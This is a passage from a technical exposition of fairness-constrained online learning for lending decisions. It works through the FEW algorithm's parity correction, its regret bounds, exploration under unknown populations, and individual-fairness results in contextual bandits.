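The obvious approach is to keep Exp4 and add the constraint to it. After each update, the learner would replace its weights with the closest weights that satisfy parity. Closeness here means relative entropy, which for two distributions p and q over the experts is

Σₑ p(e) ln(p(e)/q(e)).

It is zero if p and q are equal, and large if p puts weight on experts that q gives very little weight. With a fixed population, this projection would not worsen the regret bound against fair comparators.

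The projection is hard to compute. Pasteris and colleagues know of no formula for it, because the standard method of Lagrange multipliers leads to equations they consider intractable. A numerical method satisfies parity only approximately, and it needs one variable for every expert in every group. With 20 contexts and two actions, that is more than a million variables per group.

The problem is smaller if the learner treats every context separately, because it needs only one variable for each combination of group, context and action. Two groups, 20 contexts and two actions give 80 variables. But according to Pasteris and colleagues, the ellipsoid method, a general algorithm for convex problems, takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of variables and memory proportional to its square. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 41 million operations and 6,400 stored numbers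 for each applicant. FEW avoids the projection, and the number of operations it needs is proportional to the number of variables, here 80.

### One trial

FEW builds its policy in five steps.

1. The copy of Hedge for each group g gives a probability ξ(g, x, a) for each context and action, namely the combined weight of the experts that recommend a for x. This is the raw policy, and it is usually unfair.
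2. FEW computes the raw rate of each action in each group, ω(g, a) = Σₓ μ(g, x) ξ(g, x, a).
3. It computes each group's shortfall from the highest rate, δ(g, a) = max ω(·, a) − ω(g, a). The sum over actions of the largest shortfall is β.
4. It adds the shortfall to the probability of the action for everyone in the group, and divides by 1 + β.
5. Each person's probabilities now add up to at most 1. FEW divides whatever remains evenly among the K actions.

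Suppose again that 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, and that both copies of Hedge have put nearly all their weight on the expert "grant to high earners only". The raw approval rates are then 0.7 and 0.4. Group B's approval rate is 0.3 below group A's, and group A's refusal rate is 0.3 below group B's, so β = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

| | A, grant | A, refuse | B, grant | B, refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
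| Raw rate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Raw rate plus shortfall | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Divided by 1.6 | 0.4375 | 0.375 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| Plus half of the remaining 0.1875 | 0.53125 | 0.46875 | 0.53125 | 0.46875 |

Both groups end with an approval rate of 0.53125. The effect on an individual applicant depends on group and income.

| Applicant | Raw chance of a loan | Corrected chance |
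|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 1 | 0.719 |
| Group A, low income | 0 | 0.094 |
| Group B, high income | 1 | 0.906 |
| Group B, low income | 0 | 0.281 |

The correction is simple but changes more decisions than parity requires. If the groups are equally large, it changes the decision for about 22% of applicants. Refusing three in seven of group A's high earners would also produce parity and change only 15% of decisions.

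A third group with a raw approval rate of 0.5 would not change β, which depends only on the highest and lowest rate of each action.

### Why the corrected policy is fair

The proof has to show that every action has the same rate in every group, and that the corrected probabilities are valid.

After step 4, everyone in group g has received the same addition δ(g, a). The group's context shares μ(g, x) add up to 1, so its rate for action a has risen by exactly δ(g, a). This brings every group's rate to the highest raw rate, max ω(·, a). Dividing by 1 + β then scales every group's rate by the same factor.

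Step 5 preserves this because the remaining probability is the same for every applicant. Let S be the sum of each action's highest raw rate, which is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 in the example. The raw rates in any one group add up to 1, so its shortfalls add up to S − 1. An applicant's raw probabilities also add up to 1. After step 4 they therefore add up to S/(1 + β), regardless of the applicant's group and context, leaving 1 − S/(1 + β).

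This remainder cannot be negative. A group's shortfalls add up to S − 1, and β adds up the largest shortfall for each action, so β is at least S − 1. All the probabilities are therefore nonnegative and add up to 1, and the final rate of action a in every group is

max ω(·, a)/(1 + β) + (1 − S/(1 + β))/K.

The argument works for any raw policy, whether or not Hedge produced it. If exact Bayesian inference over the experts is too slow, the lender can use an approximation and still get exact parity, although the regret bound may no longer hold.

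### The penalty for unfairness

The correction ensures parity from the first applicant onwards, but it makes some decisions at random, which reduces accuracy as long as the raw policy is unfair. If each copy of Hedge minimised only the loss in its own group, the raw policy might stay unfair forever. For example, "Grant to high earners only" could be the most accurate rule in both groups. Then β would stay at 0.6 and FEW would keep changing a fifth of the decisions.

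FEW therefore trains the copies of Hedge together, on the loss plus a penalty equal to the unfairness:

penalised loss of φ = Σₐ ℓₜ(a) φ(gₜ, xₜ, a) + β(φ),

where φ is any policy and β(φ) is the sum over actions of the gap between the highest and the lowest group rate. The raw policy's value of β(φ) is the β of the correction step. The penalty is convex, which means that a straight-line approximation at any point never overestimates it. This property lets Hedge, whose updates are linear in the policy, work with it.

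The penalty has no effect on the comparator's loss. A fair policy has equal rates for every action, so β(φ) = 0.

The penalty on the raw policy is at least as large as the expected loss that the correction adds. Steps 4 and 5 divide each raw probability by 1 + β and otherwise only add to it, so an action with raw probability ξ keeps at least ξ/(1 + β). At most a fraction β/(1 + β) of the probability can therefore move to other actions. This fraction is less than β, and a loss is at most 1, so the correction raises the expected loss by less than β. In the example, at most 0.375 of an applicant's probability can move, and the largest actual change is 0.281.

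The regret on each trial is therefore at most the raw policy's penalised loss minus the comparator's. FEW can reduce this difference by ordinary online learning, without computing a projection.

The penalty also removes any advantage of unfairness if the applicants come from the target population. With two groups and two actions, β is twice the gap in approval rates. A gap of 0.1 therefore adds a penalty of 0.2 but reduces errors by at most 0.05, because the reduction per unit of gap never exceeds the smaller group's share of applicants, which is at most half.

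When β exceeds 1, FEW drops the applicant's loss from the objective and trains on the penalty alone, because dividing by 1 + β could otherwise make the estimated losses too noisy. The penalty is still an upper bound on the corrected policy's loss, which cannot exceed 1.

### How the experts pay

To reduce the penalty, FEW raises the loss for an action in the group with the highest rate of that action and lowers it in the group with the lowest. The change for context x in group g is μ(g, x), and it applies to each expert that recommends the action for that context. Every trial therefore updates the experts' weights for contexts and groups other than the applicant's.

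In the example, group A has the higher approval rate, so group B has the higher refusal rate. The expert "grant to high earners only" has a net charge of 0.4 in group A, which is 0.7 for approving the high earners minus 0.3 for refusing the rest. The other charges are calculated the same way.

| Expert | Charge in group A | Charge in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Grant everyone | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse everyone | −1 | 1 |
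| Grant to high earners only | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Weight moves towards stricter experts in group A and towards more lenient ones in group B, which brings the two approval rates together.

FEW also adds the applicant's own loss to the charges. As in Exp4, it divides the observed loss by the probability of the action, using the corrected probability because it drew the action from that one. Suppose the applicant is a high earner from group A who receives a loan and defaults. The loss is 1 and the probability was 0.719, so the estimate is 1.39. In group A, the total charge is then 2.39 for "grant everyone" and 1.79 for "grant to high earners only", while the charge for "refuse everyone" remains 1. Each copy of Hedge then updates its weights as usual, with the charges in place of the losses and a learning rate of h.

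### The complexity term

The regret bound depends on how far the comparator is from the learner's starting point. As before, ϑ(e) is the prior weight of expert e. The comparator can treat each group differently, and within a group it can be a mixture that follows expert e with probability ϑ*(g, e). The complexity term is

Φ = Σ_g Σₑ ϑ*(g, e) ln(ϑ*(g, e)/ϑ(e)),

the relative entropy between the mixture and the prior, summed over the groups.

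Suppose the three experts above have equal priors of 1/3. One fair comparator grants loans to all high earners in both groups and to half of the low earners in group B, which gives an approval rate of 0.7 in each group. In group A it always follows "grant to high earners only", which contributes ln 3 ≈ 1.10 to Φ. In group B it follows that expert half of the time and "grant everyone" the other half, which contributes ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41. Φ is therefore about 1.50. Group B contributes less because a mixture of two experts is closer to the uniform prior than a single expert is.

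With a uniform prior over |H| experts, each group contributes at most ln|H|, so Φ is at most M ln|H|. Different mixtures can produce the same policy, and the bound holds for each of them, so the mixture with the smallest Φ gives the tightest bound. A comparator that needs an expert with a prior of zero has an infinite Φ, so FEW has no guarantee against it.

### The regret bound

The proof tracks the distance between the comparator's mixtures and Hedge's current weights. Summed over the groups, this distance is Φ before the first trial.

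Two effects determine the expected change in the distance between the current weights and the comparator's mixtures on each trial. First, Hedge moves weight away from experts with high charges, which reduces the distance if the current weights incur a higher average charge than the mixtures would. The difference in charge is, in expectation, at least the regret on that trial, so this effect reduces the distance by at least h times the regret. Second, the noise and size of the charges can push the weights too far, which adds at most h² times the expected squared charge, averaged over the experts by weight and summed over the groups.

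The expected squared charge is at most 8K. In Exp4, the estimated losses contribute at most K, because the probability of drawing an action cancels the denominator in the estimate. In FEW, the denominator is the corrected probability, which can be as low as half the raw probability when β is at most 1, so this bound doubles to 2K. The charges for the highest rates and the credits for the lowest each contribute at most K. Squaring the sum of these parts can double the total, which gives 2(2K + K + K) = 8K.

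The distance therefore falls by at least h · (regret on the trial) − 8h²K in expectation. It starts at Φ and cannot fall below zero, so over T trials

h · regret − 8h²KT ≤ Φ.

Pasteris and colleagues set the learning rate to h = η/√(KT), where η is a constant for the user to choose. Dividing by h then gives

regret ≤ (8η + Φ/η) √(KT).

(The appendix of *Fairness with Exponential Weights* misprints this formula, with a minus sign between the two terms and √(K/T) at the end. The proof there leads to the version above.) The best choice is η = √(Φ/8), for which

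regret ≤ √(32ΦKT) ≈ 5.7 √(ΦKT).

For a lender with M = 4 groups, K = 2 actions and 1,000 experts with equal priors, Φ is at most 4 ln 1,000 ≈ 27.6, and the bounds are as follows.

| Applicants | Bound on regret | Per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,330 | 1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13,300 | 0.13 |
| 10 million | 133,000 | 0.013 |

For the first 1,768 applicants, the bound exceeds the number of decisions, so it guarantees nothing. After 100,000 applicants, it is 13 extra mistakes per hundred decisions. If the best fair mixture of experts errs on 20% of applicants, the lender's expected error rate is then at most 33%, which would be a poor result for a real lender. After 10 million applicants, the expected error rate is at most 21.3%.

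A lender that learns only from the loans it grants can again count every refusal as a loss of 1/2. This doubles the bound to 26,600 after 100,000 applicants.

Exp4, run separately for each group with no fairness constraint, has a regret bound of √(2MKT ln|H|), or 3,300 for the same 100,000 applicants. With a uniform prior, FEW's bound is four times as high. The factor comes from a constant in the proof, which is 8 for FEW and ½ for Exp4, and it does not grow with T, K or the number of groups or experts. Parity on every trial therefore leaves the order of the guarantee unchanged, although the two lenders have different comparators and the fair one may be less accurate.

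With a single group, every policy satisfies parity, and FEW's problem is ordinary bandits with expert advice. The lower bound of Chase and colleagues then applies, so the dependence of FEW's regret on K, T and the number of experts is close to the best possible. The single-group case does not show whether regret must also grow with √M.

The bound holds on average over FEW's random draws, and a single run can do worse. For Exp4, *Explore no more* (2015) changes the loss estimates slightly and obtains a bound that holds with any chosen probability below 1. That bound's leading term is twice that of Exp4's bound on the average. *Fairness with Exponential Weights* has no such result for FEW.

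### Unstructured contexts, graphs and running time

With a list of 1,000 experts, the lender competes only with mixtures of those experts. It can instead compete with every fair policy by allowing all Kᴺ rules that assign an action to each context. Hedge can handle this many rules by learning separately for each context, starting with equal probabilities for all actions. The penalty still links the contexts because the group rates depend on all of them.

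In this unstructured case, each context in each group contributes at most ln K, so

Φ ≤ MN ln K.

With four groups, 20 contexts and two actions, Φ can reach 55, and the bound after 100,000 applicants is about 18,800. With 1,000 contexts, Φ can reach 2,773 and the bound is about 133,000, more than the number of applicants. The lender then sees each combination of group and context only 25 times on average, too few to learn about each one separately.

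Similarities between contexts can reduce Φ. Suppose the contexts are the vertices of a graph, with edges between contexts that the lender expects to need similar decisions. A good policy may then divide the graph into a few clusters and treat everyone in the same group and cluster alike. Pasteris and colleagues use a prior that favours such policies and show that the expected complexity term is of order

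ln(NK) · Σ_g θ(g),

where θ(g) measures how many edges the clustering for group g cuts, with each edge weighted by its effective resistance.

Effective resistance is the electrical resistance between two vertices when every edge of the graph is a one-ohm resistor. The resistance between the two ends of an edge is low if many other routes connect them. It also equals the probability that the edge belongs to a random spanning tree, a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a loop. So θ(g) is the expected number of cut edges in a random spanning tree.

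Herbster and Robinson (2018), in *Online Prediction of Switching Graph Labelings with Cluster Specialists*, illustrate the difference with two clusters of equal size, in which every vertex is linked to every other vertex in its cluster. For example, if each cluster has 500 contexts and each context is also linked to one partner in the other cluster, a policy that treats the clusters differently cuts 500 edges, but θ is only about 3. Up to a constant factor, each group then contributes 3 ln 2,000 ≈ 23 to Φ, compared with up to 693 without the graph. The improvement depends on the graph being right. If good decisions vary within the clusters, a comparator that follows the clusters will be inaccurate, and one that does not will cut more edges.

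To use the graph, FEW draws a random spanning tree and arranges its vertices in a line by depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before turning back. Herbster and Robinson note that the line has at most twice as many cuts as the tree. On a line, Hedge can use the forward-backward algorithm, a fast method of Bayesian inference for chains in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours.

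In the unstructured and graph cases, the running time per trial is of order MNK, the number of probabilities in a policy. For 20 contexts and two groups, this is the 80 mentioned earlier. With a general list of experts, FEW looks up every expert's recommendation for every context in every group, so the time is of order MN|H|. *Fair Exploration and Exploitation* gives a faster algorithm, FexEx, for unstructured contexts. If the population is fixed, FexEx needs time of order K(N + ln M), because the raw rates change in only a few groups at a time.

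FEW can also handle contexts that vary continuously, such as exact income, provided the lender can compute what share of each group falls into any range. Each group starts as a single range, and after each trial FEW splits the latest applicant's range in two. The policy treats everyone in the same group and range alike, so parity over the ranges is parity over the whole population. The number of ranges grows with the number of applicants, and the time per trial is of order KT.

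### What FEW requires

FEW needs the applicant's group as an input, because it keeps separate weights for each group and its correction adds a different amount in each. In the example, a high earner has a 91% chance of a loan in group B and a 72% chance in group A. A lender that is not allowed to treat two people with the same income differently because of their group cannot use FEW.

The best learning rate η depends on Φ, which the lender has to guess in advance because its value depends on which fair policy turns out best. If the guess is four times too high or too low, η is off by a factor of two and the bound rises by only 25%. If the guess is off by a factor of 100, the bound is about five times as high.

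Under full-information feedback, where the lender eventually learns whether its decision was right for every applicant, including those it refused, it can avoid guessing by running several copies of FEW, each with twice the learning rate of the previous one, and using Hedge to choose between them. About ln T copies are enough, and the combined policy is still fair because any mixture of fair policies is fair.

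Under bandit feedback, or if the outcomes of refused applicants remain unknown, nothing substitutes equally well for knowing Φ. Marinov and Zimmert (2021) proved in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits* that no algorithm can match the best guarantee for every class in a nested sequence of policy classes at once, even when the data are i.i.d. Their result has no fairness constraint, but it applies to FEW's problem when there is only one group. A lender can still fix η in advance, but the part of the bound that depends on the comparator's complexity then grows in proportion to Φ instead of √Φ. With η = 1, the bound for the lender with 1,000 experts is 15,900 after 100,000 applicants, compared with 13,300 when η is tuned.

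The learning rate also depends on T. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a learning rate for Exp4 that falls over time and doesn't require T, which multiplies Exp4's bound by √2. A lender using FEW can restart the algorithm whenever the number of applicants has doubled, which multiplies FEW's bound by about 3.4.

The regret bound assumes an oblivious adversary, so it does not cover cases where the lender's decisions affect who applies later or who can repay.

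*Fairness with Exponential Weights* reports no experiments in its February 2025 version. Parity needs no experimental confirmation, because the proof covers every trial. The regret is harder to judge, since a worst-case bound can be far above the regret on real data. The proof does not show whether FEW would make closer to 13 extra mistakes per hundred or closer to one.

The parity is exact only if the target population is correct. Suppose the lender believes that 70% of group A have high incomes, but the true figure is 60%. The policy in the example then approves 0.6 × 0.719 + 0.4 × 0.094 ≈ 47% of group A but 53% of group B, a gap of about six percentage points. The algorithm would not detect this gap, because it computes its rates from the lender's figures. A lender that has to estimate the population from its own applicants will therefore usually have some disparity.

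## Fairness on every trial when the population is unknown

A lender that does not know the population cannot tell in advance whether a policy treats the groups alike. It can still guarantee fairness from the first applicant, but only by making decisions that do not depend on the applicant until it has enough data. Even after that, its guarantee must allow some difference in how the groups are treated.

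### Constant decisions as safe exploration

Suppose the lender must keep false positive rates equal, which means granting loans to the same proportion of future defaulters in each group. If it grants loans only to high earners, each group's false positive rate is the share of its defaulters who are high earners. A new lender does not know these shares. They could be 30% in both groups, or 60% in one and 10% in the other, so the lender cannot guarantee that the rule is fair.

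"Grant everyone" has a false positive rate of 100% in both groups, and "refuse everyone" has a rate of 0%, whatever the population. A lottery that gives every applicant the same chance also has equal rates in both groups. Only constant policies like these are exactly fair in every possible population. Of these, "grant everyone" is the most useful for learning, because the lender finds out who repays, while "refuse everyone" provides no outcomes.

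An ordinary bandit algorithm explores by trying different rules on real applicants, and some of those rules may be unfair. The lender also cannot rely on the records these rules produce. If it has lent only to high earners, every defaulter in its records is someone it accepted. The recorded false positive rate is then 100% in both groups, even if the true rates are 60% and 10%.

*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) reports a lending experiment in which the algorithm explores by offering everyone a loan for a fixed number of steps, then learns a policy under an equal opportunity constraint with a slack of 0.1. The learned policy had a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.37 for a race-blind policy.

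### Equal false positive rates with one-sided feedback

Bechavod and colleagues give an algorithm with a guarantee for two groups, whose applicants arrive independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. Feedback is one-sided, and the lender may use random mixtures of the classifiers in a finite set H. The comparator is the most accurate mixture whose false positive rates differ by at most γ between the two groups. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the lender uses must have a gap of at most γ + s, where s is the extra slack.

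The lender needs extra slack because no finite number of observations can determine a gap exactly. If the best policy has a gap of exactly γ, the lender can never rule out from the data that the gap is slightly larger, so without extra slack it could never safely use that policy.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. It grants a loan to each of the first n applicants and records who defaults.
2. It uses these records to estimate the false positive rates of every classifier, and keeps the mixtures of at most two classifiers whose estimated gap is small enough.
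3. It runs a bandit algorithm over these mixtures for the remaining trials, counting every refusal as a loss of 1/2.

Mixtures of two classifiers are enough because there is only one gap to control. Each classifier can be plotted as a point with its error rate and gap as coordinates, and the mixtures fill the polygon around these points. The lowest error rate within the permitted gap is on an edge of the polygon, and each edge joins two classifiers. For example, suppose one classifier is wrong about 10% of applicants and has a gap of 0.2, while another is wrong about 14% and has a gap of −0.1. A lender that uses the first classifier a third of the time and the second the rest of the time has a gap of zero and is wrong about 12.7% of applicants. If the permitted gap is 0.05, the lender can use each classifier half of the time and be wrong about 12%.

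Exp4 can carry out the last step by treating a fine grid of mixtures as its experts. This adds little to the regret but takes a lot of computation. A set of 1,000 classifiers contains almost 500,000 pairs, and the lender can mix each pair in many proportions.

Bechavod and colleagues therefore also give a version that does not list the mixtures. It assumes an oracle, a routine that finds the classifier in H with the lowest weighted error on any given data. They make the oracle respect the fairness constraint by adding a penalty for the gap, much like the penalty λ in the threshold rules for statistical parity. The algorithm calls the oracle repeatedly to find a distribution over mixtures that has low estimated regret and still tries each decision often enough to keep the loss estimates reliable. It also gives both decisions a small minimum probability. This preserves fairness because it amounts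 to mixing in "grant everyone" and "refuse everyone", which are both fair. The running time per trial is polynomial in T, but Pasteris and colleagues point out that the exponent is not given.

The proof assumes that defaulters from each group make up a constant share of all applicants. If one group had almost no defaulters, the lender would need far more loans to estimate that group's false positive rate. The proof also assumes that H contains the two constant rules and the two rules that accept exactly one group.

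### The trade-off between slack and regret

The number of exploratory loans determines both the slack and the regret. With n loans, the lender can estimate false positive rates to within about 1/√n, so the extra slack is also about 1/√n. The exploratory loans add at most n to the regret, and the bandit algorithm adds about √T. If n = T^(2α), then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

extra slack ≈ T^(−α) and regret ≈ T^(2α), for α from 1/4 to 1/2.

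Setting α below 1/4 would give the lender more slack but would not improve the order of regret, because the bandit algorithm's √T term would remain. With α = 1/2, exploration takes up all T trials. For a lender with a million applicants, the formulas give these figures.

| α | Exploratory loans | Extra slack | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
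| 1/2 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the lender grants every loan and never uses what it has learned. In the top row, regret is of order √T, the same as without a fairness constraint, so Bechavod and colleagues call the effect of fairness on regret mild.

A simpler method also achieves the figures in the middle row. The lender grants about T^(2/3) exploratory loans, picks the policy that looks best among the fair ones, and uses it for the remaining trials. After n exploratory loans, that policy's error rate may exceed the comparator's by about 1/√n, or T/√n extra mistakes over the whole run, so the lender needs a long exploration phase. The bandit algorithm can start after only √T exploratory loans because it keeps learning about accuracy while it lends, but its estimates of fairness come entirely from those first loans.

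The constants that the table ignores are large. Suppose the two groups are equally large, 30% of each would default, and H contains 1,000 classifiers. After 10,000 exploratory loans, the lender has seen 1,500 defaulters from each group. For a single classifier with a false positive rate of 20%, the estimated gap would typically be off by about 0.015. But the guarantee has to cover all 1,000 classifiers at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, every estimated gap is within 0.14 of the true one with 99.9% probability. To be sure of keeping the comparator, the lender has to admit mixtures with an estimated gap of up to γ + 0.14, and their true gap may be as large as γ + 0.28. By the same calculation, guaranteeing a true gap of at most γ + 0.01 would take about eight million exploratory loans. The actual gap would usually be much smaller than the guaranteed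 one, because the inequality is conservative and many classifiers make similar decisions.

A lender can also choose a fixed slack that does not shrink as T grows. The regret is then of order

ln(|H|/δ)/s² + √T ln(|H|/δ).

The first term, for exploration, grows at most logarithmically with T, so it becomes negligible over a long enough run. The learner therefore incurs much less regret if a regulator tolerates a permanent gap of a few percentage points than if it requires the gap to approach zero.

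### Why no algorithm can avoid the trade-off

Bechavod and colleagues prove that any algorithm with slack T^(−α) must have regret of order T^(2α) against exactly fair policies in some population. Their proof uses two almost identical populations. The lender has four classifiers: the two constant rules and two rules called A and B. The table gives each classifier's error rate and gap in false positive rates, where s is the lender's slack.

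| Classifier | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | Error 0.25, gap 4s | Error 0.25 − 2s, gap 0 |
| Rule B | Error 0.25 − 2s, gap 0 | Error 0.25, gap 4s |
| Grant everyone | Error 0.5, gap 0 | Error 0.5, gap 0 |
| Refuse everyone | Error 0.5, gap 0 | Error 0.5, gap 0 |

In population 1, the lender may use rule A with probability at most 1/4, since a quarter of 4s is s. The same limit applies to rule B in population 2. A lender that knew the population would always use the fair rule.

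A lender that does not know the population has to use its records to tell the two populations apart. They differ so little that each applicant provides at most 64s² of information, measured by relative entropy. For a number of trials proportional to 1/s², the records look nearly the same in both populations, so the lender must behave nearly the same in both. It therefore has to obey both limits, using rules A and B at most about a quarter of the time each. On each trial, it then has to use a constant rule with probability at least 0.49 − 2δ.

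Each use of a constant rule adds at least 0.25 expected mistakes compared with the fair rule, because the constant rules err on half of applicants and the fair rule errs on less than a quarter. If δ is small, the lender's regret grows by about 0.12 per trial during this period, to a total of order 1/s². Setting s = T^(−α) gives a total of order T^(2α), which matches the algorithm's bound for α between 1/4 and 1/2.

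This argument doesn't depend on how the lender explores, and it would apply even if the lender saw every outcome. But it establishes only how the regret grows. The proof covers a period of 1/(320,000 s²) trials, which is about three trials when the slack s is 0.001, so it doesn't show that a lender with a million applicants must have regret anywhere near that in the earlier table.

### Estimating the population for statistical parity

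Statistical parity does not depend on who repays. The lender sees every applicant's group and context, so it can estimate the target population from refused applicants as well as accepted ones. Pasteris and colleagues describe two ways to run FEW with an estimated population.

One option is to use the empirical distribution, meaning each context's share of the applicants seen so far in each group. FEW's correction step then gives exact parity on these past applicants on every trial, among the groups that have appeared. The lender does not have to start with constant decisions, but its true approval rates may differ across groups, especially early on.

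Suppose again that 70% of group A and 40% of group B have high incomes, and that under the policy, high earners in each group are 62.5 percentage points more likely than low earners to get a loan. After 100 applicants from each group, sampling error typically causes a true gap of about 4 percentage points between the groups' loan rates. After 10,000 from each group, the gap is typically about 0.4 points.

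The empirical distribution changes with every applicant, so few fixed policies would qualify as comparators. Pasteris and colleagues therefore let the comparator change from trial to trial, as long as it is fair with respect to the current distribution. To compete with it, FEW uses Fixed Share in place of Hedge. Fixed Share returns a small part of the weight to every option after each update, so it can change course quickly when a different option becomes better. The complexity term becomes, up to logarithmic factors in K and T,

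Φ ≈ MN + (the sum of all changes in the comparator's probabilities).

After m applicants from a group, one more applicant changes the share of any context in that group by at most about 1/m. If the comparator's probabilities change by similar amounts, each moves by a total of only order ln T over the whole run. The running time per trial stays at order MNK. However, the method treats every context separately, and the shares are unreliable unless the lender sees each context many times, so it suits 20 income bands better than exact incomes.

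For contexts such as exact income, FEW can again split each group into finer and finer ranges if the group's applicants arrive independently from a fixed distribution. The ranges form a tree, with the whole group at its root. FEW now splits a range only after at least n applicants have fallen into it, and records the proportion that fell into each half. The estimated share of any range is the product of the proportions on the path from the root to that range. If 70% of a group earn more than £30,000, and 40% of those earn more than £60,000, the estimated share of the top range is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%.

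The required n depends on the height h of the tree, which is the largest number of successive splits, and on the permitted gap ε. The derivation takes three steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a proportion estimated from n applicants is off by more than e with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2e²n). The tree contains at most T such proportions, so the probability that any of them is off by more than e is at most 2T exp(−2e²n).
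2. The approval rate in a range is the average of the rates in its two halves, weighted by the proportions. If both proportions are off by at most e, the split adds at most 2e to the error in the rate. After h levels, the error for a whole group is at most 2he, and the gap between two groups is at most 4he.
3. For a gap of at most ε, e has to be ε/(4h). For a failure probability of at most δ, 2T exp(−2e²n) has to be at most δ. Solving for n gives

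n ≥ 8h² ln(2T/δ)/ε².

Pasteris and colleagues print 8 ln(2T)(h/ε)², which omits δ. With that number of observations, the bound on the failure probability is exactly 1, so it guarantees nothing. The second step, however, is looser than necessary. The two proportions at a split sum to 1, so if one is too high by e, the other is too low by e, and the split adds at most e to the error. A quarter as many observations are therefore enough.

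The number of observations required is still large. For a million applicants, a tree of height 3, a gap of 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula with δ gives about 138,000, or 34,000 with the tighter second step. Until a group reaches that number, everyone in it has the same chance of a loan. If no group has reached it, parity requires this chance to be the same for everyone, so the lender must again use a constant rule. FEW can at least learn which constant rule is best, and need not grant every loan. Dividing incomes more finely prolongs this phase, because doubling the height of the tree quadruples n.

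### Fairness between individuals or actions

Group constraints apply to averages, so a lender can satisfy them by mixing two unfair rules. Constraints on each pair of individuals or actions allow less of this averaging, and learning under them can be harder.

*Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) considers a lender that receives one applicant from each of K groups on each trial and chooses one of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the lender must never give one applicant a higher chance of being chosen than another unless the first applicant's expected repayment is higher. The best policy meets this requirement automatically, so fairness can reduce accuracy only while the lender is still learning applicants' expected repayments.

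In the simplest version, each group's expected repayment is a fixed number. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each group and must choose two groups with equal probability as long as their intervals overlap. Suppose the intervals are 0.60 to 0.80 for group A, 0.50 to 0.70 for group B and 0.40 to 0.55 for group C. The lender can be confident that A has a higher expected repayment than C. But A and B might be equal, and so might B and C, so the algorithm must choose A with the same probability as B, and B with the same probability as C, and therefore A with the same probability as C.

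Such a chain can connect all K groups. After t trials, the lender has about t/K observations of each group, so each interval is about √(K/t) wide. A chain of K intervals can therefore span K√(K/t). Summing this possible loss over all T trials gives a regret of order √(K³T), up to a logarithmic factor.

Joseph and colleagues prove that the dependence on K, the number of groups, is unavoidable. In their hard case, the groups' expected repayments rise from 1/3 to 2/3 in steps so small that telling two neighbours apart takes on the order of K² ln(1/δ) observations of a group. The lender therefore has to choose at random for about K³ ln(1/δ) trials, and its loss per trial does not shrink during that time. Without the fairness requirement, the lender can start learning after a number of trials proportional to K. With ten groups and ignoring constants, that is 10 trials, compared with more than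 1,000 under the requirement.

The difference can become exponential when applicants have individual features. Suppose that an applicant repays only if they have every feature on an unknown list, such as a degree and no earlier defaults. With 20 possible features, there are 184,756 types of applicant who have exactly ten. Each type satisfies a list that none of the others do, so seeing the others default doesn't show whether that type will repay. A lender that may make mistakes, and sees every outcome, can start by assuming that all 20 features are required. Each time it wrongly refuses a repayer, it removes the features that person lacks, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. A fair lender may not favour anyone based on such a guess. Joseph and colleagues prove that it can lose a constant amount per trial for a number of trials exponential in the number of features. If expected repayment is instead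 a linear function of the features, the number of such trials is only polynomial.

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) removes the restrictive requirement of exactly one applicant per group, so a company can consider any number of applicants from each group and hire several. Its algorithms likewise give no applicant preference until it is certain that the applicant is better.

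Fairness adds much less regret if actions rarely have nearly equal expected rewards. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies fairness between a fixed set of actions, such as the creators whose videos a platform can show. On every trial, and for every possible viewer, the platform may choose one creator with higher probability than another only if that creator's expected reward is higher. If rewards are linear in the viewer's features, the best achievable regret grows like log² T, compared with log T without fairness.

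A rough calculation explains the extra logarithm. To be almost certain of a ranking over the whole run, the platform needs a margin of about √((ln T)/t) after t trials. Zhang and Wang assume that the share of viewers for whom two creators are closer than some margin is at most proportional to that margin. The platform therefore has to choose at random for about √((ln T)/t) of viewers, and loses up to the same amount on each. The expected loss on trial t is about (ln T)/t, which adds up to ln² T over the run. A platform without the constraint can follow its best guess, which is typically off by only √(1/t), so its losses add up to ln T. For a million viewers, the extra factor is about 14. The result also assumes that each creator is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers.

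Another form of individual fairness requires similar people to have similar chances. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the probability of an action differ between two contexts by at most L times the distance between them. This condition does not refer to the population, so a lender can check it before the first applicant arrives and satisfy it exactly on every trial. The paper's algorithms explore by tossing a fair coin for each applicant for √T trials, up to a logarithmic factor.

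Not knowing the population still increases the regret. Without the constraint, the lender would approve everyone on one side of a boundary and refuse everyone on the other. Under the constraint, the chance of approval has to rise gradually across the boundary, and the best place for this slope depends on how many applicants are on each side. If there are more good applicants just above the boundary than bad ones just below it, the lender should shift the slope to approve more people near the boundary. With d features, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the slope's best position can vary along it.

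Xue and colleagues show that for a fixed L and at least four features the best achievable regret is of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)),

up to logarithmic factors. With up to three features it remains of order √T. For a million applicants and ignoring constants, the added term is 10,000 with four features and about 215,000 with ten, while √T is only 1,000. The lower bound, which they prove for distances that add up the differences in each feature, holds even if the lender already knows which action is better for every applicant. The difficulty comes entirely from the unknown distribution of applicants. Easier populations do not show this effect. In most of their simulations with four features, the regret grew roughly like √T because the best chance of approval was the same all along the boundary. In a simulation where it varied, the regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted exponent of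 2/3.

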